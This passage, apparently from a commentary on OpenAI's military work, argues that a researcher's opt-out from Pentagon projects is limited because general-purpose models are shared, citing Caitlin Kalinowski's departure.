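The opt-out is less useful than it sounds, because OpenAI makes general-purpose models. A researcher who has never worked on a Pentagon project may still have helped train the model the Pentagon uses. To avoid contributing at all, that researcher would probably have to leave the company, as Caitlin Kalinowski did.
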